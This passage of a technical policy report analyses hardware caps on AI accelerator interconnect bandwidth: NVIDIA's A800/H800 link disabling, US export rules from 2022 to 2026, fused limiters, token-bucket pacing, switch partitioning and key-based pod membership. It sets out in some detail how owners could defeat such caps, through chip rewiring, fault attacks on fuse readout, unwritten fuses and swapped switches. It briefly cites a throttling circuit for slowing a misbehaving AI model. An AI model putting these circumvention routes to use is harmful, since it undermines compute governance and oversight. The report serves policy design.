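| H800 | 8 (inferred) | 400 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 528 GB/s |

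If NVIDIA capped the A800 and H800 at 400 GB/s by disabling whole links, it disabled four on the A800 and ten on the H800. It could instead have slowed every link, but the A100's links would then have run at two-thirds of their speed and the H100's at four-ninths. Those would be odd settings, so disabling whole links is the simpler explanation.

NVIDIA has not published how it reduced the link bandwidth of the A800 and H800. Its statement is consistent with fuses that directly gate the links, with wires missing from the package, or with fuses read by signed firmware at start-up. In the last case, NVIDIA might be able to restore the links even though its customers could not. The two chips therefore show that a maker can sell bandwidth-limited chips in volume under a rule that rewards the limit, but they are much weaker evidence of how well such a limit resists a determined owner.

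### What counted towards 600 GB/s

The threshold applied to the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs". The only exception was traffic to and from volatile memory, the working memory that loses its contents without power. The entry does not name PCIe, but on a plain reading it counts, because it connects the accelerator to chips that aren't memory. A separate entry with much lighter controls began at 150 GB/s, so the A800 stayed on the control list.

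Even with PCIe included, NVIDIA cut more links than the 600 GB/s limit required. The A800 could have kept ten links, for a total of 564 GB/s, and the H800 nine, for 578 GB/s. NVIDIA may have wanted a safety margin or a layout that was easy to build. For example, eight links, unlike nine, divide evenly among the four switches of a Hopper server. Intel seems to have gone closer to the limit with the Chinese version of its Gaudi 2 accelerator, which reportedly kept 21 of 24 Ethernet ports, the most that fit under 600 GB/s when PCIe is counted.

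Under a technical note to the rule, exporters had to use the highest transfer rate that the maker claimed in a manual or brochure. This is convenient for customs officers but a poor basis for a permanent cap, because a brochure for the A800 lists 400 GB/s whether the missing links have no wires or could be enabled by a firmware update. "Programmable" was the only word in the entry that related to permanence, and the entry did not define it or mention physical changes to the chip.

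The exception for memory would also need careful wording in any future rule. Read literally, it would exclude data that two accelerators exchange by writing to and reading from the same memory chips. This was not a practical concern for the A800, whose fast memory is inside its own package, but a bandwidth cap with the same wording would give designers a reason to connect accelerators through shared memory.

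### Why the bandwidth test lasted thirteen months

The bandwidth test took effect on 21 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the main entry with effect from 17 November 2023. The new entry covers any chip with a "total processing performance", essentially the old processing score under clearer definitions, of at least 4,800. It also covers data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 and have a "performance density", the score divided by chip area, of at least 5.92. A second tier applies to somewhat weaker chips. The A800 and H800 both score above 4,800, so their slower links no longer exempted them.

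The document is inconsistent about the transfer rate. A commenter had asked how to calculate it over all inputs and outputs, evidently because of the ambiguity about PCIe. The agency replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the criteria later in the same document contain no transfer rate. A summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that the rule removes "interconnect bandwidth" from the tests for restricted chips. The reply is probably left over from an earlier draft.

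That summary attributes the removal to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. In the rule itself, the agency is more specific, saying it had learned that certain chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. It does not name the A800 or the H800 there, but they fit the description. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the processing threshold, and fell outside the 2022 entry only because of its bandwidth.

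The remaining bandwidth was more than enough to join chips into a large cluster. An A800 can still send 200 GB/s in each direction over NVLink, while gradient synchronisation in the Llama 3.1 example needed about 1 GB/s per chip. The cut mostly affected training methods that split each layer of a model among the chips of one server, and DeepSeek's engineers avoided this. The 2022 controls also did not cover the cluster network. When a commenter asked about routers and switches, the agency replied that it had not intended to control telecommunications equipment. The test failed because its threshold was far too high to limit clusters, so its failure is poor evidence against a much lower cap.

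The agency wanted the density test to prevent buyers from combining many smaller chips into something as powerful as the restricted ones, the same worry that motivates bandwidth caps. A cap would make such a combination inefficient. The 2023 rule instead restricts the smaller chips themselves, which avoids any question about links but also covers chips whose buyers never meant to combine them.

*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) lists three quantities that US rules have limited: total processing performance, device bandwidth and performance density. Chip designers can still improve anything a rule leaves out, as NVIDIA's products for China show. The 2022 rule allowed fast arithmetic on a chip with slow links, and the A800 and H800 had that combination. The 2023 rule dropped the bandwidth test, so NVIDIA had no reason to cut bandwidth on the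 H20, which it designed for that rule. The H20 has the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth but only about 15% of its 16-bit arithmetic throughput.

### Interconnect bandwidth in the US rules of 2026

The criterion came back in a narrower form in April 2025, when NVIDIA reported in a filing that the US government now required a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned about the chips being used in a supercomputer. A chip with fast links could therefore need a licence even if its arithmetic was slow. Fortune (2025) reported that in late July the US signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all. It is unclear whether the April notice, which the government sent directly to NVIDIA, still applies to other chips.

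The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, opened the way for licensed sales to China of NVIDIA's H200 and comparable chips. Applications for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter must state it and explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.

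An independent laboratory in the United States must then confirm the declared figures, including interconnect bandwidth, and may test a representative sample. This is clearly better evidence than the brochure. A future cap could use the same procedure to measure the links of exported chips. But measuring 400 GB/s doesn't prove that the chip could never reach 900 GB/s. To certify a permanent cap, the laboratory would also have to examine how the bandwidth is limited, which would probably require design documents from the maker.

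Another rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

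Connections between sites also matter in this rule, but it sets no data rate for them. Several sites count as one if they are "linked", which the law firm describes as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That description depends on how an operator uses the connection. Two sites on a slow line could count as linked if they work as one system, and a hardware cap on that line would not obviously change their status.

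As of the end of 2026, the main published US thresholds for AI chips are based on processing performance, performance density and memory bandwidth. A maker would gain nothing under these thresholds by permanently disabling half of a chip's links. Makers therefore no longer have the commercial incentive that led to the A800. A regulator who wanted capped chips would have to create a new incentive, such as the exemption that Kulp and his colleagues at RAND had in mind.

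### What it would take to restore a lane

If a fuse acts directly on a lane and the maker has closed every override, an owner who wants the lane back has to alter the silicon. The owner first has to expose the chip without damaging the memory stacks in the same package. The next step is to find the few relevant structures among tens of billions, on a chip for which only the maker has drawings, and change connections far too small to see under an ordinary microscope. The chip then has to run again at around 700 watts.

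Rewiring a chip could in principle switch a disabled lane back on. Chip companies own instruments that rewire individual chips, which they use to test a fix before paying for new masks. But the work is slow, requires rare skills and destroys some of the chips. Even if the rewiring succeeds, the lane may not work, because the maker may have disabled it for being faulty or never tested it at full speed.

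A laboratory has to find the right structures only once, because they are in the same place on every chip of that model, and it can share their location with others. But the physical work must be repeated on each chip. If one instrument could restore one chip per day, an assumed rate that may be optimistic, a government with 10,000 eight-chip servers would need 219 years of instrument time to restore all 80,000 chips, or a little over two years with a hundred instruments. The maker can add to the work by giving each lane its own fuse and gate, because if a single bit disables ten links, one alteration may restore all ten.

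A link also needs two working ends. On a chip like the H800, restoring the links of one accelerator achieves little while its neighbours can still receive only 200 GB/s each, so the owner has to modify nearly every chip to undo a per-chip cap.

A pod that relies on fuses to close its scale-up exit is much more vulnerable. The chips inside can combine their gradients first, so the pod needs only one restored chip to send the result. If the government in the example had arranged its 80,000 chips in pods of 128, it would need to restore 625 chips, one per pod, and a single instrument would finish in less than two years. Six restored Hopper links carry 150 GB/s each way, enough for the 131 GB/s of uncompressed gradients that each pod exchanged in the Llama example.

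To restore wires missing from the package, the owner would have to detach the chip from its substrate and mount it on a new substrate with the full wiring. This must also be repeated for every chip, and each attempt can ruin an expensive part. But packaging factories do similar work every day, so a country with such factories might find this easier to do in volume than rewiring silicon.

An attacker may also leave the fuse alone and interfere with its readout. Hobbyists have defeated start-up checks on games consoles by disturbing the chip's electrical signals at the right moment, and sellers later offered small add-on boards that did this automatically. A similar attack on an accelerator would still need hardware for every chip, but each copy might be cheap once somebody had developed the design. The two-fuse encoding makes the attack harder because a fault has to produce one exact wrong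 value. The chip can also read the fuse array several times and keep the lane off if the readings differ.

The cheapest way around the cap may be to leave the fuses unwritten, which requires no laboratory. Capped and uncapped chips of the same design are identical until the tester writes the fuses, so a plant that skips this step, by mistake or for a bribe, ships chips with all their lanes working. Sampling of the kind the January 2026 rule allows would probably catch a whole batch of them but could easily miss a few, and a pod needs only one uncapped chip.

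## Can the chip's own link controllers hold the limit?

A link controller can hold traffic to almost any rate, including the 1 Mb/s that removing lanes cannot reach. The circuit that does this is small and built from standard parts. The limit is permanent only if the maker builds it into the chip so that no software can change it, and no maker has announced such a chip. A controller also handles only one chip's traffic, while a pod cap applies to many chips together.

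### Three ways to slow a link

When a link starts up, the controllers at its two ends first train it. They send known patterns over the lanes, find out which lanes work, and agree on how many lanes to use and on a signalling rate, which is the number of symbols sent per second on each lane.

Once the link is running, the controllers regulate the flow of packets with credits. The receiver gives the sender a credit for each unit of free buffer space. The sender uses credits as it transmits and stops when it has none left. As the receiver empties its buffer, it returns the credits.

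A maker could build a cap into either process. The controllers could train the link at a lower signalling rate or with fewer lanes. They could also pace the packets by holding back outgoing ones even when the receiver has room and by returning credits late for incoming ones.

A PCIe link has the same signalling rate and lane count in both directions, so reducing either slows both directions equally. Pacing lets the maker set separate inbound and outbound limits, which a pod needs for loading a model.

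### What owners can already slow down

Current PCIe controllers can run at several speeds. The Linux driver *bwctrl.c* (Gagniuc) lets software choose among six signalling rates, from 2.5 to 64 billion transfers per second on each lane. The driver writes the target rate to a register, then retrains the link, which is necessary for the change to take effect. It then checks the speed the link reached. According to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *PCIe Bandwidth Controller* (2024), the driver exists to save power and reduce heat.

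The driver never sets a rate above the highest one that both ends support, so a limit at one end of the link is enough. If an accelerator supports only the lowest rate, a faster host processor can't raise the link's rate. The lowest rate will also remain available for years, since Das Sharma (2023) lists full compatibility with the earliest PCIe generation among the goals for PCIe 7.0.

Recent PCIe controllers can also change the number of lanes while data is flowing. Earlier versions lost several microseconds at each change, according to Cadence, which sells chip design software. In the newer mode, at least one lane stays active throughout, and the device at the other end of the link can reject a change. Rambus' *Revolutionizing Power Efficiency in PCIe 6.x* demonstrates the company's controller going from four lanes to one without interrupting traffic.

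Running a Hopper chip's PCIe link on one lane instead of 16, at the lowest rate, would cut its bandwidth from 64 GB/s each way to about 0.25 GB/s. A pod of 128 chips would still have 32 GB/s in total. The Llama 3.1 405B example needed 131 GB/s for uncompressed gradients, so ordinary training would run about four times slower, but low-communication training would hardly slow down.

NVLink has similar settings. In the manual for its command-line tool, NVIDIA lists five bandwidth modes: full, three-quarters, half, minimum and off. It gives no figure for the minimum and does not explain how the chip slows the links. A separate command keeps a chosen number of links active and puts the others to sleep. If the command accepts eight links, an administrator could limit an H100 to 400 GB/s, the bandwidth of an H800, and later use the same command to restore the full 900 GB/s.

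The manual describes the five modes as deprecated for Blackwell and later chips, but NVIDIA's *NvLink Methods*, which documents the programming interface, includes a "Reduced Bandwidth Mode" for individual chips from those generations. It also includes a system-wide setting for Hopper and later chips, which only the root user (the account with full control of the machine) can change. In most data centres the owner controls that account, so these settings show only that NVIDIA's links can run slower on command.

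### Pacing packets with a token bucket

Pacing can limit a link to far less than the speed of one lane, because the lane still runs at full speed but carries no data most of the time. The usual rule is the token bucket, which gains r tokens per second and holds at most b. Sending a byte uses one token, and a packet has to wait until the bucket holds enough tokens for the whole packet. In any period of t seconds, the link can therefore carry at most b + r × t bytes.

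Suppose r is 125,000 bytes per second (1 Mb/s) and b is 500,000 bytes. After a quiet period the bucket is full, and a 300 KB picture can leave at the link's full speed. If a second 300 KB picture follows at once, its first 200 KB also leave immediately, and the last 100 KB take 0.8 seconds. From then on, data leaves at 125 KB/s. At most 450.5 MB can leave in an hour, and the burst accounts for only 0.5 MB of that.

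The burst allowance thus helps an honest operator send occasional pictures without giving a training run much extra bandwidth. But the bucket should be empty when the chip starts, because otherwise an owner could send a burst, restart the chip and send another.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) gives a circuit for a simple limiter of this kind. A counter increases by one every clock cycle. When it reaches a chosen number C, it issues one credit and starts again. A small buffer holds the next piece of data until a credit is available. In the paper's example, each piece is 256 bits, the clock runs at 1,410 MHz and C is at most 8, so the slowest setting passes about 45 Gb/s.

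The same circuit can enforce a much lower limit with a larger counter. For 1 Mb/s, C has to be about 361,000, which needs a 19-bit counter instead of a 3-bit one. This adds 16 flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each, to a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

### What the simulated limiter did

Ma and Forzani designed their limiter for a different purpose, which is to slow a running AI model if it seems to be misbehaving, without shutting down the whole chip. The limiter therefore sits inside the chip, between the L2 cache (a fast memory that all the computing units share) and the on-chip network. They tested it in a simulator set up to resemble an NVIDIA A100.

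When the cache sent data at one-eighth of its normal rate, the chip processed prompts 66% more slowly but generated answers only 19% more slowly. Prompt processing handles many tokens at once and depends heavily on the cache, while generating an answer depends more on the chip's main memory. The new rate took effect within one clock cycle, and performance settled after 5,000 to 7,000 cycles, or about five microseconds.

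The limiter needed 10,400 flip-flops for the cache's 40 banks, almost all of them in the buffers that hold waiting data. A link controller already has buffers for packets, so adding a limiter there could need even fewer flip-flops.

Ma and Forzani's circuit can be applied to external links, and they note that it can be adapted to other buffers in the chip. Their measured slowdowns can't be applied to external links, because they reflect a model that can't get data from the chip's own memory, whereas a pod cap should leave a model inside the pod at full speed. Ma and Forzani did not test NVLink, PCIe or a training run.

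Their argument that software cannot get around the limit does not apply to links between pods either. They say that well-written programs on the chip already adapt to the available memory, so little room for improvement remains after a cut. Between pods, developers have found ways to reduce traffic a great deal. Covenant's settings reduced it about 2,200-fold, so a cap on external links has to be far deeper than the eightfold cut in the simulation.

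In the simulation, requests piled up in the queue for main memory when the cache responded more slowly. Packets waiting for a capped link could similarly fill buffers that other traffic needs, and at 1 Mb/s they would wait a long time. The capped traffic therefore needs its own queue, so that packets between chips in the pod can pass.

### Where to keep the number

Ma and Forzani's circuit takes its limit from a setting that a trusted authority can change at any time. They assume that neither the AI model nor a human attacker can alter the hardware or reach the setting through software, and anyone building a permanent cap has to make that assumption true.

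The maker can fix the limit in the chip's logic at design time. Every chip made from that design then has the same limit, and changing it requires new manufacturing masks. The maker can instead write the limit into fuses after testing, so one design can serve several products. A writable register is the most convenient place to store the limit, but the limit is then only as secure as the software that can write to the register.

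A chip can also combine fuses with a register. The controller applies the lower of the two values, so software can tighten the limit but never raise it above the fused value. PCIe speeds already work this way, since software can request any rate but the link runs no faster than the hardware supports.

Even if the limiter's number is fixed, the bandwidth it allows can change with packet size and clock speed. Ma and Forzani's limiter counts pieces of data that are all the same size, but PCIe packets vary. Software can normally set the maximum amount of data in a packet to between 128 and 4,096 bytes. If the limiter counted packets, an owner could raise the cap 32-fold by changing this setting, so it has to count bytes. An owner who can speed up the limiter's clock by 20% also gets 20% more bandwidth, unless the limiter uses a separate clock with a fixed speed.

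As with a disabled lane, an owner would have to alter each chip in a laboratory to change a limit fixed in logic, or in fuses that the logic reads directly. An inspector would again need the design documents, because a speed test cannot rule out a hidden command that switches the limiter off.

### The PCIe exit and what it costs to close

A cap on the scale-up links alone can be bypassed. According to NVIDIA's manual, traffic between chips goes over PCIe when an administrator turns NVLink off. The owner doesn't have to write new software to use this route. The cap must therefore also cover the PCIe controller and, on products like Grace Hopper, the separate link to the host processor. The manual lists commands to read that link's status, errors and power state, but none to slow it down.

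O'Gara and colleagues suggested adding delay to PCIe as a deterrent. In Ma and Forzani's simulation, making the cache take eight times as long to respond cut the speed of writing answers by 80%. It cut the speed of reading prompts by only 3%, because the chip could do plenty of other work during the delay. Gradient exchange is a bulk transfer, so delay may not slow it much either. Delay reduces bandwidth only if the controller also limits how much data can be in transit at once. For example, with at most 128 KB in transit and a round trip of one millisecond, the link carries no more than 128 MB/s.

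A low PCIe limit first affects honest use when the operator loads a model. The table shows how long one chip takes to receive its share of Llama 3.1 405B, about 51 GB, when the model is split across 16 chips. The two full-speed figures come from National Taiwan University (2023).

| PCIe limit per chip, each way | Time to load 51 GB |
|---|---|
| 121 GB/s (PCIe 6.0, 16 lanes) | 0.4 seconds |
| 31.5 GB/s (PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes) | 1.6 seconds |
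| 0.25 GB/s (one lane at the lowest rate) | 3.4 minutes |
| 1 MB/s | 14 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 4.7 days |

An operator who runs the same model for weeks would barely notice three or four minutes of loading, but several days would be a problem, so a very low cap on outbound traffic has to allow faster inbound traffic. The outbound cap can still slow inbound traffic, because an accelerator often fetches data by sending read requests to the host's memory, and those requests count as outbound traffic. If a request takes 20 bytes and brings back 512, an outbound limit of 1 Mb/s also limits incoming data to about 3.2 MB/s. The host can avoid this by writing the model into the accelerator's memory, so that the accelerator doesn't have to request it.

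PCIe also carries training data, saved copies of the model and, in many inference systems, the intermediate results of long conversations. Operators store those results in the host's memory so that the model doesn't have to reread the conversation. For Llama 3.1 405B they take up about 0.5 MB per token, so a 10,000-token conversation requires about 320 MB for each of the 16 chips. Transferring that much to a chip takes five milliseconds at 64 GB/s but 43 minutes at 1 Mb/s. At Meta's measured speed the chips could reread the conversation in two seconds, so the operator would do that instead and lose some capacity.

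Dividing a pod's allowance among its chips is harder, because each controller counts only its own traffic. A 128-chip pod running Llama 3.1 405B needs 17 KB/s to send all its answers, and if any chip may send them, every chip needs that full allowance. A developer who uses all 128 allowances at once gets 2.2 MB/s, enough to send one of Covenant's 2 GB updates in about 15 minutes. Covenant's participants spent 20 minutes computing between updates, so the cap would barely slow the sending side.

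Dividing the allowance equally would leave each chip 133 bytes per second, probably too little even for the status messages that every accelerator exchanges with its host. The maker could instead give most of the allowance to one or two chips in each pod. The others would still need to send status messages, and a developer could hide data in that traffic.

A very low PCIe cap is also practical only where one scale-up network connects the whole pod, as in a 72-chip rack. In a pod of separate eight-chip servers, the cap would throttle the pod's internal traffic too.

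### Encryption as a way to recognise the pod

If a scale-up network extends beyond the pod, a controller needs to send packets to chips in the pod at full speed and all others slowly. It can't reliably distinguish them by destination address, because software assigns the addresses, and an owner could give a chip in another pod an address that belongs to this one.

Cryptographic keys are harder to fake. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that high-performance chips could encrypt all the traffic they send to other chips, so that whoever issues the decryption keys could limit how many chips can work together. In a fixed pod, each chip would receive keys only for the other chips in the pod. If the owner connected a chip from elsewhere, that chip could not read the data it received.

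The rate limiter slows the traffic, and the keys give it a reliable way to tell which traffic to slow. The controller sends packets at full speed only if it can encrypt them for a chip in the pod. Everything else goes through the token bucket, including the answers to users, which have to be readable outside the pod.

Some of the hardware exists. The H100 can already encrypt its PCIe traffic with AES-GCM, a standard method that also detects tampering. O'Gara and colleagues expect that protecting computations spread over several chips would require the same for NVLink. The encryption hardware would need much more capacity, since a Hopper chip's NVLink is about seven times as fast as its PCIe connection, and a Rubin chip's NVLink is four times as fast as Hopper's. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to build it, because customers want to protect their models from theft. Its manual now includes a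 multi-chip mode for confidential computing, the industry's name for this protection. But a cap has to hold even against the customer this feature is meant to protect, so somebody else would have to control the keys.

That control is hard to reconcile with a permanent limit. Chips fail regularly in large clusters, and each replacement needs keys before it can join a pod. Whoever can issue those keys can also issue keys for extra chips. The maker could reduce this risk by giving each controller a fixed number of key slots, such as 71 in a 72-chip pod. An owner who extracts the keys from one chip could still connect an outside device in its place, but those keys would not work in other pods.

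O'Gara and colleagues mention occasional random identity checks between chips as a fallback if the encryption hardware does not become available, but expect them to be less secure. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose a separate secure processor for each accelerator, which would inspect, block or encrypt everything going in and out. Every such processor would enforce at least a maximum cluster size. Their design covers both NVLink and PCIe, but the rules are in updatable firmware, so regulators could change them and the cap would not be permanent.

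### Years of lead time

Neither a limiter in the logic nor encryption on every NVLink port can be added to existing chips, because both have to be part of the design before the factory makes the masks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that significant changes to an accelerator could take several years to reach production. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues estimated that their secure processor would take several years to develop. A simple limiter should take less time than encryption or a secure processor because its parts are standard, but it still has to wait for the next new chip.

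If the maker adds the limiter to a chip that it is already designing, it doesn't have to pay for an extra set of masks. The delay is a bigger drawback, because makers keep selling uncapped chips in the meantime. If sales doubled every year, makers would sell about as many capped chips in the first full year as all the uncapped chips sold before it. Capped chips would soon outnumber uncapped ones, but the older chips would still work. Covenant's run used only about 135 chips at a time, so even a small share of the old stock would matter.

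## Can the switch that joins the chips hold it?

A switch can keep outside accelerators off a scale-up network, and NVIDIA already sells servers whose switches have no free port for connecting one. But a switch cannot cap a pod's bandwidth by itself, because data that leaves an accelerator over PCIe bypasses the switch.

### Counting the ports

A scale-up switch sends each packet out through the port that its forwarding table lists for the destination, so an outside accelerator needs a free port to join. In an eight-chip Hopper server, each accelerator has 18 links, split 5, 5, 4 and 4 across four switches. Together, the accelerators use 144 of the switches' 256 ports. At 25 GB/s each way per port, the 112 free ports could carry 2.8 TB/s in each direction, more than three-quarters of what the eight accelerators can send together.

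Customers can't use the free ports on the standard board to connect a second board, according to the user guide for Fabric Manager, the program that sets up these switches (NVIDIA, 2019, updated since). Two of the older A100 boards could still form a group of 16 accelerators. The eight-chip Blackwell board has no free ports. It has two switches with 72 ports each, and each accelerator has nine links to each switch, which uses all 144 ports.

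The GB200 NVL72 rack also has no spare switch ports. Each accelerator has one link to each switch chip, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, so the 72 accelerators use all 72 ports on each of the 18 switch chips. The switch chips sit in nine separate trays. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes the wiring between these and the 18 accelerator trays as a passive backplane, meaning it contains no active electronics. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that the newer Vera Rubin rack also has nine switch trays.

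### What the switch could limit

A maker could reduce each accelerator's bandwidth by installing fewer switch chips. With six instead of 18, each accelerator in an NVL72 would have six connected links and 300 GB/s each way, the 2022 export threshold. But the other 12 links on each accelerator would still work, so the owner could restore the bandwidth by adding switch trays.

NVIDIA limited the H800 by cutting whole links, not through the switch. Its guide confirms that each H800 has eight links, rather than 18 slower ones, and lists the same generation of switch as for the H100. Eight H800s need only 64 of the 256 switch ports, so a shortage of ports isn't what limits each one to 400 GB/s.

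A switch can also slow its ports. An overheating NVSwitch can put its links into a single-lane mode, which would halve the speed of a two-lane Hopper link. But every port in a full switch leads to an accelerator in the group, so slowing the ports would slow the internal traffic that a pod cap is not supposed to limit.

A rate limiter on the switch's external port would slow only the traffic that leaves the pod, and it would count the traffic of all the chips together. The accelerators' own link controllers can't easily do either. If a pod had a single external port, a limit of 1 Mb/s there would cap all the scale-up traffic leaving the pod. However, an inference pod doesn't need an external scale-up port, because answers to users leave through PCIe and a network adapter, so the maker can leave the port out.

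Leaving out the external connectors limits the size of the group more than its speed. The 72 accelerators still communicate at full speed, but there is no port for a 73rd. An inspector can check for the connectors by looking at the tray.

The owner can still free switch ports by unplugging accelerators. In two neighbouring NVL72 racks, the owner could rewire one switch chip to serve 36 accelerators from each rack and change the routing to match. The racks could then exchange 36 × 50 GB/s = 1.8 TB/s each way, almost 14 times what a pod needed for uncompressed gradients in the Llama 3.1 405B example.

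Forwarding tables can also exclude devices that are physically connected. Cloud companies use this to rent parts of one server to different customers. NVIDIA's software divides the accelerators into groups that may communicate over NVLink, called partitions, and programs the switches to deny access to accelerators outside each partition. If an accelerator sends a packet that the switch's access rules don't allow, its NVLink traffic stalls and the driver aborts the job. But a forwarding table only matches addresses to ports, so if the owner replaces an accelerator with another device that uses the same address, the table alone won't stop packets from reaching it.

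### Who configures the group today

The tables stay fixed only if no one changes the software that writes them. In an eight-chip Hopper server, that software is Fabric Manager, which normally runs as a background service with administrator rights in the server's operating system. The owner installs it and can edit its settings in a text file.

When several customers share a server, Fabric Manager can run in a separate virtual machine that they can't reach. This protects customers from each other. But the company that operates the server still controls that machine, and a bandwidth cap has to hold against that company.

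Blackwell systems have a second program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, which NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand software. The Subnet Manager calculates the forwarding tables and writes them to the switches. Both programs still run on the host in eight-chip servers, but in the NVL72 they run on the switch trays as part of NVOS, an operating system that NVIDIA's *Software* describes.

An NVL72 starts with all 72 accelerators in one partition. An administrator logged in to the rack's leading switch can create, change or delete a partition with a single command, according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* also mentions programming interfaces for customers and other companies.

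A maker could lock this arrangement more easily than it could lock software on the host, because it supplies the switch tray's operating system as one package and could leave those commands out. The limit would then hold only if the owner couldn't install a different version. A stronger design would store a list of permitted connections in fuses, and the switch would drop any packet the list doesn't allow, whatever the forwarding table contains.

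If the fused list specified individual accelerators, the owner could not replace a broken one. O'Gara and colleagues raise this problem for fixed pods in general. A list of permitted port pairs avoids it because the replacement uses the old accelerator's port, but the switch would also accept any other device plugged into that port.

NVIDIA's guide describes an audit tool that could help an inspector by reading a switch's hardware tables and printing the number of links between each pair of accelerators. But the tool runs on a machine the operator controls, so the operator could falsify its output. The tool also doesn't support eight-chip Blackwell servers.

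### Ways around the switch

O'Gara and colleagues object that switches receive information only about directly connected devices. This matters little inside the group, because every switch in the eight-chip server and the NVL72 links directly to every accelerator and can count them all. But if an owner trains one model on 100 racks, each switch still has 72 accelerators attached, carries ordinary internal traffic, and gets no information about the other 7,128. The Subnet Manager maps the whole NVLink network, but that map also ends at the edge of the rack. A limit on the total number of chips in a cluster therefore needs information from somewhere else.

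A closed scale-up network does not by itself prevent training across boards. The standard eight-chip B200 board has no free NVLink port, but participants in Covenant's training run could still train together on B200s because they exchanged their updates over the internet.

The owner may also be able to connect the accelerators without the switch. NVIDIA's early DGX-1 servers and its four-chip Hopper board connect accelerators directly, so NVLink itself doesn't require a switch. If accelerators from a switched server also accept direct connections, an owner could run one link from each of six Hopper chips to another pod and get 150 GB/s each way. The maker has to prevent this in the chip, for example by having the link controllers accept only a switch that proves its identity with a cryptographic key. That check could also stop the owner from installing an uncapped switch.

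An administrator can set an A100 board to continue at five-sixths of its bandwidth if one of its six switches fails. If a switch is missing from a Hopper server, the accelerators fail to register with the NVLink network and applications don't start. An owner therefore can't just remove a capped switch from a Hopper server, but an uncapped switch of the same model might work in its place.

### Helios and open standards

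AMD's Helios rack also joins 72 accelerators, but over a network based on Ethernet. Dozens of companies support the standard, UALoE (Ultra Accelerator Link over Ethernet), according to CRN's *HPE Backs AMD’s ‘Helios’ AI Server Rack With Bespoke Juniper Scale-Up Switch*. Each accelerator has 18 connections, which AMD calls stations, spread over the rack's six switch trays. An even split would put three of each accelerator's stations on each tray.

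Each tray contains two Tomahawk 6 switch chips from the American chip maker Broadcom. ServeTheHome reports that each chip has 512 lanes at 200 Gb/s and that Helios uses 432 of them. Each accelerator so gets six lanes on each of the 12 switch chips, or 1.8 TB/s each way in total. The advertised 260 TB/s for the rack therefore counts both directions, as NVIDIA's figures do.

The other 80 lanes on each switch chip could carry 2 TB/s each way. The tray's manufacturer may determine whether they are connected to anything. ServeTheHome describes the scale-up wiring as all copper, but *204.8T of switching capacity per tray in the AMD Helios AI rack* (2026) mentions heavy bundles of external fibre in HPE's version. An inspector would have to trace those fibres to find out whether any extend the scale-up network beyond the rack.

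An open standard makes it much easier for a buyer to substitute an uncapped switch. AMD offers Helios as a reference design for other manufacturers, and HPE's Juniper subsidiary is developing its own switch tray with Broadcom. That tray runs SONiC, an open-source network operating system, so an owner may also be able to modify its software. AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* describes the switch chips as standard Ethernet parts. AMD's cost comparison lists an ordinary 64-port Ethernet switch with the same Broadcom chip at about $66,000.

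Twelve switches at that price, one for each switch chip in the rack, would cost about $800,000. But an owner may need to replace only one tray, because AMD designed Helios to keep all 72 accelerators connected when a path fails. A single external lane on the new tray would carry 25 GB/s, which is 200,000 times a 1 Mb/s cap.

An ordinary Ethernet switch would not fit the Helios connectors and might lack functions that UALoE needs, but a company that already builds switches could manage both problems. The standard could require accelerators to reject any switch without an approved key. The cap would then hold only if every manufacturer built it in and protected its keys.

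With NVLink, a regulator mostly has to deal with one company, NVIDIA. NVIDIA has begun opening NVLink through NVLink Fusion, which it describes as combining its network with other companies' chips. But an owner who wants an uncapped NVLink switch would probably still have to take one from an unrestricted NVIDIA system. Swapping it in is easier if NVIDIA sells capped and uncapped switches that fit the same machines.

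### With a limit on the chip, or without one

A switch limit is most useful with accelerators whose links the maker has already disabled. An owner who restores ten links on an H800 can connect them to the many unused ports on the current switches. If each switch had only 16 working ports, enough for two links from each of the eight chips, the restored links would be useless without new switches. The owner of 10,000 such servers would have to alter 80,000 chips and replace 40,000 switches.

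The combination also helps a pod that relies on fuses to close its scale-up exit. With fuses alone, one restored chip could send the gradients for all the others through that exit. If the switches also have no external port, that chip has to be wired directly to another pod.

A switch limit on its own is worth considering for accelerators that already exist. Nobody can add a limiter to a finished chip, but the NVL72's switches are in separate trays, so NVIDIA could in principle supply nine capped trays for a rack without changing its 72 accelerators. A switch limit may also be enough if a regulator only wants to restrict how many chips can work together at scale-up speed, for example to eight instead of 72. This would make the largest models slower to train and more expensive to run, but the eight-chip groups could still exchange gradients through their network adapters.

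## What do separate Ethernet and InfiniBand adapters let through?

Separate network adapters let through all the data that servers exchange in an ordinary large training run, even if the chipmaker caps or removes every NVLink connection. DeepSeek trained a leading model of 2024 on chips with less than half the usual NVLink bandwidth, using one InfiniBand adapter per chip. A chipmaker can limit this traffic only by capping PCIe, or by putting the network ports on the chip and capping them there.

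### How wide the exit is

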